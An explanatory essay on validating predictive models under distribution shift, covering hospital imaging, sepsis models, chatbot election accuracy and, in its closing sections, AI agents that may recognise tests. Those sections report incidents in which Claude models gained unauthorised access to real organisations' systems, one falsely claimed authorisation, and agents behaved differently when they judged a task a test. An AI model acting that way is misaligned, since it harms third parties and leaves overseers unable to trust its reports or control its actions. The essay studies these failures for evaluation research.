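At the first hospital, a δ of 2 raises the share of patients aged 65 or over from 20% to 65% and lowers accuracy from 92.4% to 89.9% (the approximation gives 89.6%). Even if every patient were 65 or over, accuracy would be 88.0%, so no stress test on age could lower it to the true 83.0%. If the files recorded the scanner, the same δ would raise the share of portable scans from 10% to 45% and lower accuracy to 86.8% with no change in ages.

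The limit on δ matters too. In an example from Thams and colleagues, a model predicts disease partly from whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, which doctors do for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. With no limit, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. A modest limit rules this out, and within it, ordering fewer tests for everyone hurts the model more than ordering more.

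Another test used a classifier that labels computer-generated faces as male or female, and let attributes such as baldness and lipstick become more or less common. The worst shifts the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to an average of 87.4%, close to the predicted 86.3%. Searching directly through reweighted estimates found milder shifts, under which accuracy averaged 88.9%, well above the predicted 82.1%. This second search probably favoured shifts whose estimates were too low by chance.

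Thams and colleagues warn that the result can be too optimistic if the listed shifts leave out important real changes. The method also holds the distribution of images fixed for any given set of attributes. A stress test that varies the share of portable scans would therefore not cover badly calibrated portable machines.

### Labelling a random sample from the target

A random sample of labelled target scans reflects every axis of shift, so even a small sample is informative. At 83% accuracy, 105 scans give a 95% interval of about ±7.2 points, or 75.8% to 90.2%. About a hundred labels are therefore enough to cast serious doubt on the reweighted estimate, however many source scans were used to compute it.

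The sample has too few labelled scans to settle whether the model meets the hospital's 85% threshold, which lies inside the interval. The hospital would need about 1,350 scans to narrow the interval to ±2 points and separate 83% from 85%. With the current sample, it would accept the model if its rule is to use it unless the sample shows it to be below 85%, but reject it if the rule requires evidence that it is above 85%. The hospital should choose between these rules before it sees the result. I would choose the stricter one, since the hospital can keep its present way of reading scans while it collects more labels.

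Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. If a fifth of the scanned patients have pneumonia, the study needs at least 500 to 1,000 scans. The hospital also needs enough scans from each department, because an overall accuracy of 83% would not show that accuracy in intensive care is 75.8%.

The sample has to be random because ordinary care produces labels only for the patients who get tested. Ulichney and Coston propose a correction for this selection, but it works only if the recorded properties account for any link between who gets tested and who is ill.

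### Rolling out in stages and continuing to label

A cautious hospital would first run the model without showing its results to doctors, so that the model can't influence their decisions or the labels. It would then use the model in one department, and take a new labelled sample before extending the model to each of the others.

The hospital would also keep labelling scans after launch. Suppose it uses the model only in its clinic, where accuracy is 90.2%, and labels 100 random scans a month. The clinic then replaces many of its fixed scanners, which raises the portable share to 50% and lowers accuracy to 83.0%. Accuracy on one month's sample would fall below the normal range about two times in three, and accuracy on three months' samples combined would do so about 96% of the time. A count of scans by machine would show the change within days, but only if the hospital had thought to track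 this beforehand.

A drop in one measure doesn't always mean the model has got worse. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has a risk score that can flag the tenth of its primary-care patients most likely to die or enter hospital within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) studied scores for more than five million veterans a year. The patients' average age was 62.1 in every year, but the share of flagged patients who had one of these outcomes fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores. Nineteen inputs shifted markedly, mostly during the pandemic, but retraining the model without the inputs the team linked to the drift did not reduce the drift.

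Their figures suggest that this happened because fewer patients died or entered hospital. The share of *all* patients who did so fell by about a fifth, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The model flagged about 48% of these patients in both years, and it separated high-risk from low-risk patients roughly as well as before. The extra false alarms still waste staff time, but a better list of inputs might not have prevented them.

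A model's predicted risks can become less accurate even when its ranking of patients does not steadily worsen. Van Calster and colleagues describe this in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, did not steadily decline. But its average predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate.

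Using a model can also change the outcomes used to judge it, a problem that Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) discuss in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Suppose 25 of every 100 patients flagged by a model would fall seriously ill without treatment, and early treatment prevents this in 10 of them. Only 15 of the 100 warnings then look correct, even though the model is as accurate as before and has helped patients.

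Labels may also arrive too late to reveal a drop in performance promptly. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes an online retailer's model for predicting which new customers wouldn't buy again within a year. The training data came from customers who joined before the firm's first "buy one, get two free" promotion. For customers who joined after it, the AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.676. The firm had to wait for a year of purchases to be sure who had left, although its marketing department knew about the promotion from the start.

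The rules for withdrawing the model should therefore include events as well as scores. The hospital could pause the model if a labelled sample shows accuracy below 85%, if the portable share rises by more than 10 points (a 10-point rise would lower accuracy by about 1.8 points), or if anyone replaces a scanner or changes the laboratory test for pneumonia. It also has to decide who can pause the model and how staff will read scans in the meantime.

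### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

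*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) later combined this result with two other studies and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In the largest of the three, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very ill.

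Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from how each labeled sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Because the hospitals also differ, we can't tell from the AUROCs alone how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the hospital.

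In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 case. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but sepsis alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the alerts may have been at least as accurate as before. Pausing them could still have been reasonable, because staff had to deal with every alert and had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

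In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it. It did better than the first version at every site.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the test |
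|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

These results are much better, but a fifth health system couldn't just copy a threshold from one of the four. Even after local tuning, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranges from 14 to 37 across the four systems. MetroHealth has the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags are correct than at Emory or Oregon because sepsis is rarer at MetroHealth.

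The last column also limits the claim. Following Epic's advice, the team excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, because the model's scores for them are unreliable. Counting those cases as missed would lower the share caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Michigan's AUROC also depends on the counting method. It is 0.82 if each visit counts once, but 0.72 if every score counts, with a new score produced every 15 minutes.

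Doctors were also seeing the alerts during the test. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, and so make the model look more accurate. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed close to its earlier level at all four sites, which is some evidence against a large effect. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model locally. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

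### Chatbots and the route by which people reach them

Tests of chatbots can also differ from ordinary use in ways that nobody has listed. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports from the October results that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, and OpenAI's ChatGPT one time in ten.

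McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that Anthropic objected that part of the nonprofit's test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. Ordinary voters use the website or the app, so the test may have missed a shift caused by the access route. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results through the web interface.

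That is the right kind of check, because the mix of routes can't bias the result much if both routes have about the same error rate.

The check covers only that one axis. Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, describes a study of another axis, the person asking, although the researchers say it is too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias. Using real questions makes what a test asks more realistic, but the test won't reproduce a voter's earlier conversations, location or follow-up questions unless the testers include them.

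### AI agents that may recognise a test

For AI agents, an important axis may be whether the agent thinks it is being tested. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 1% of the tasks it thinks are tests and 6% of those it thinks are real. If it recognizes 90% of test tasks as tests and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests, it will break the rule in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5% of tasks during testing, but in 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 6% = 5.5% of tasks after deployment.

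The error could also go the other way, if an agent is more reckless when it thinks its environment isn't real. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examined four cases where this seemed possible. Anthropic had given Claude models security exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

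By September, Anthropic thought its July explanation of the first three incidents was too simple. It had suggested that the models believed their targets were part of a simulation, and the company said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Anthropic had replayed parts of the records with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, but clearer signs that the situation was real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and it responded to a different property.

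| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real target |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Further evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Explicit instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission, but further evidence that the exercise was real did not change it. A tester who had varied only how realistic the exercise looked would have concluded that the model behaved consistently, and would have missed the effect of permission.

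A model's answers about what it believes are at best partial, noisy evidence of its beliefs. In 75% of replays, Opus 4.7 stated that it had authorisation, but whenever the researchers asked who had granted it, the model answered that it had none.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its permitted scope, but Anthropic has since added one. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Because the test has no real cases, it doesn't overlap with settings where the model's surroundings are real,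 and reweighting can't create that overlap.

Replaying records of real incidents comes closer to actual use. At the points where the original models had taken harmful steps, Opus 5 declined to continue in all replays of one incident, about half of another and almost none of a third, so a good result on one incident would have been a poor predictor of results on the others. The replays also gave Opus 5 a history of another model's actions and let it take only one turn, so they can't show whether it would have reached that point by itself.

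Searching existing records also has limits. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a set that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious. Those records came largely from the company's own tests and training, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs among customers. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack, but says that building tests that represent how a model behaves after deployment is an open research problem.

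A developer can also use protections that don't depend on knowing the relevant axis. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a developer can't cut off the internet when the task requires it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too. An agent that needs the internet therefore also needs limits on what it may do online and a monitor that can stop it while it is running.
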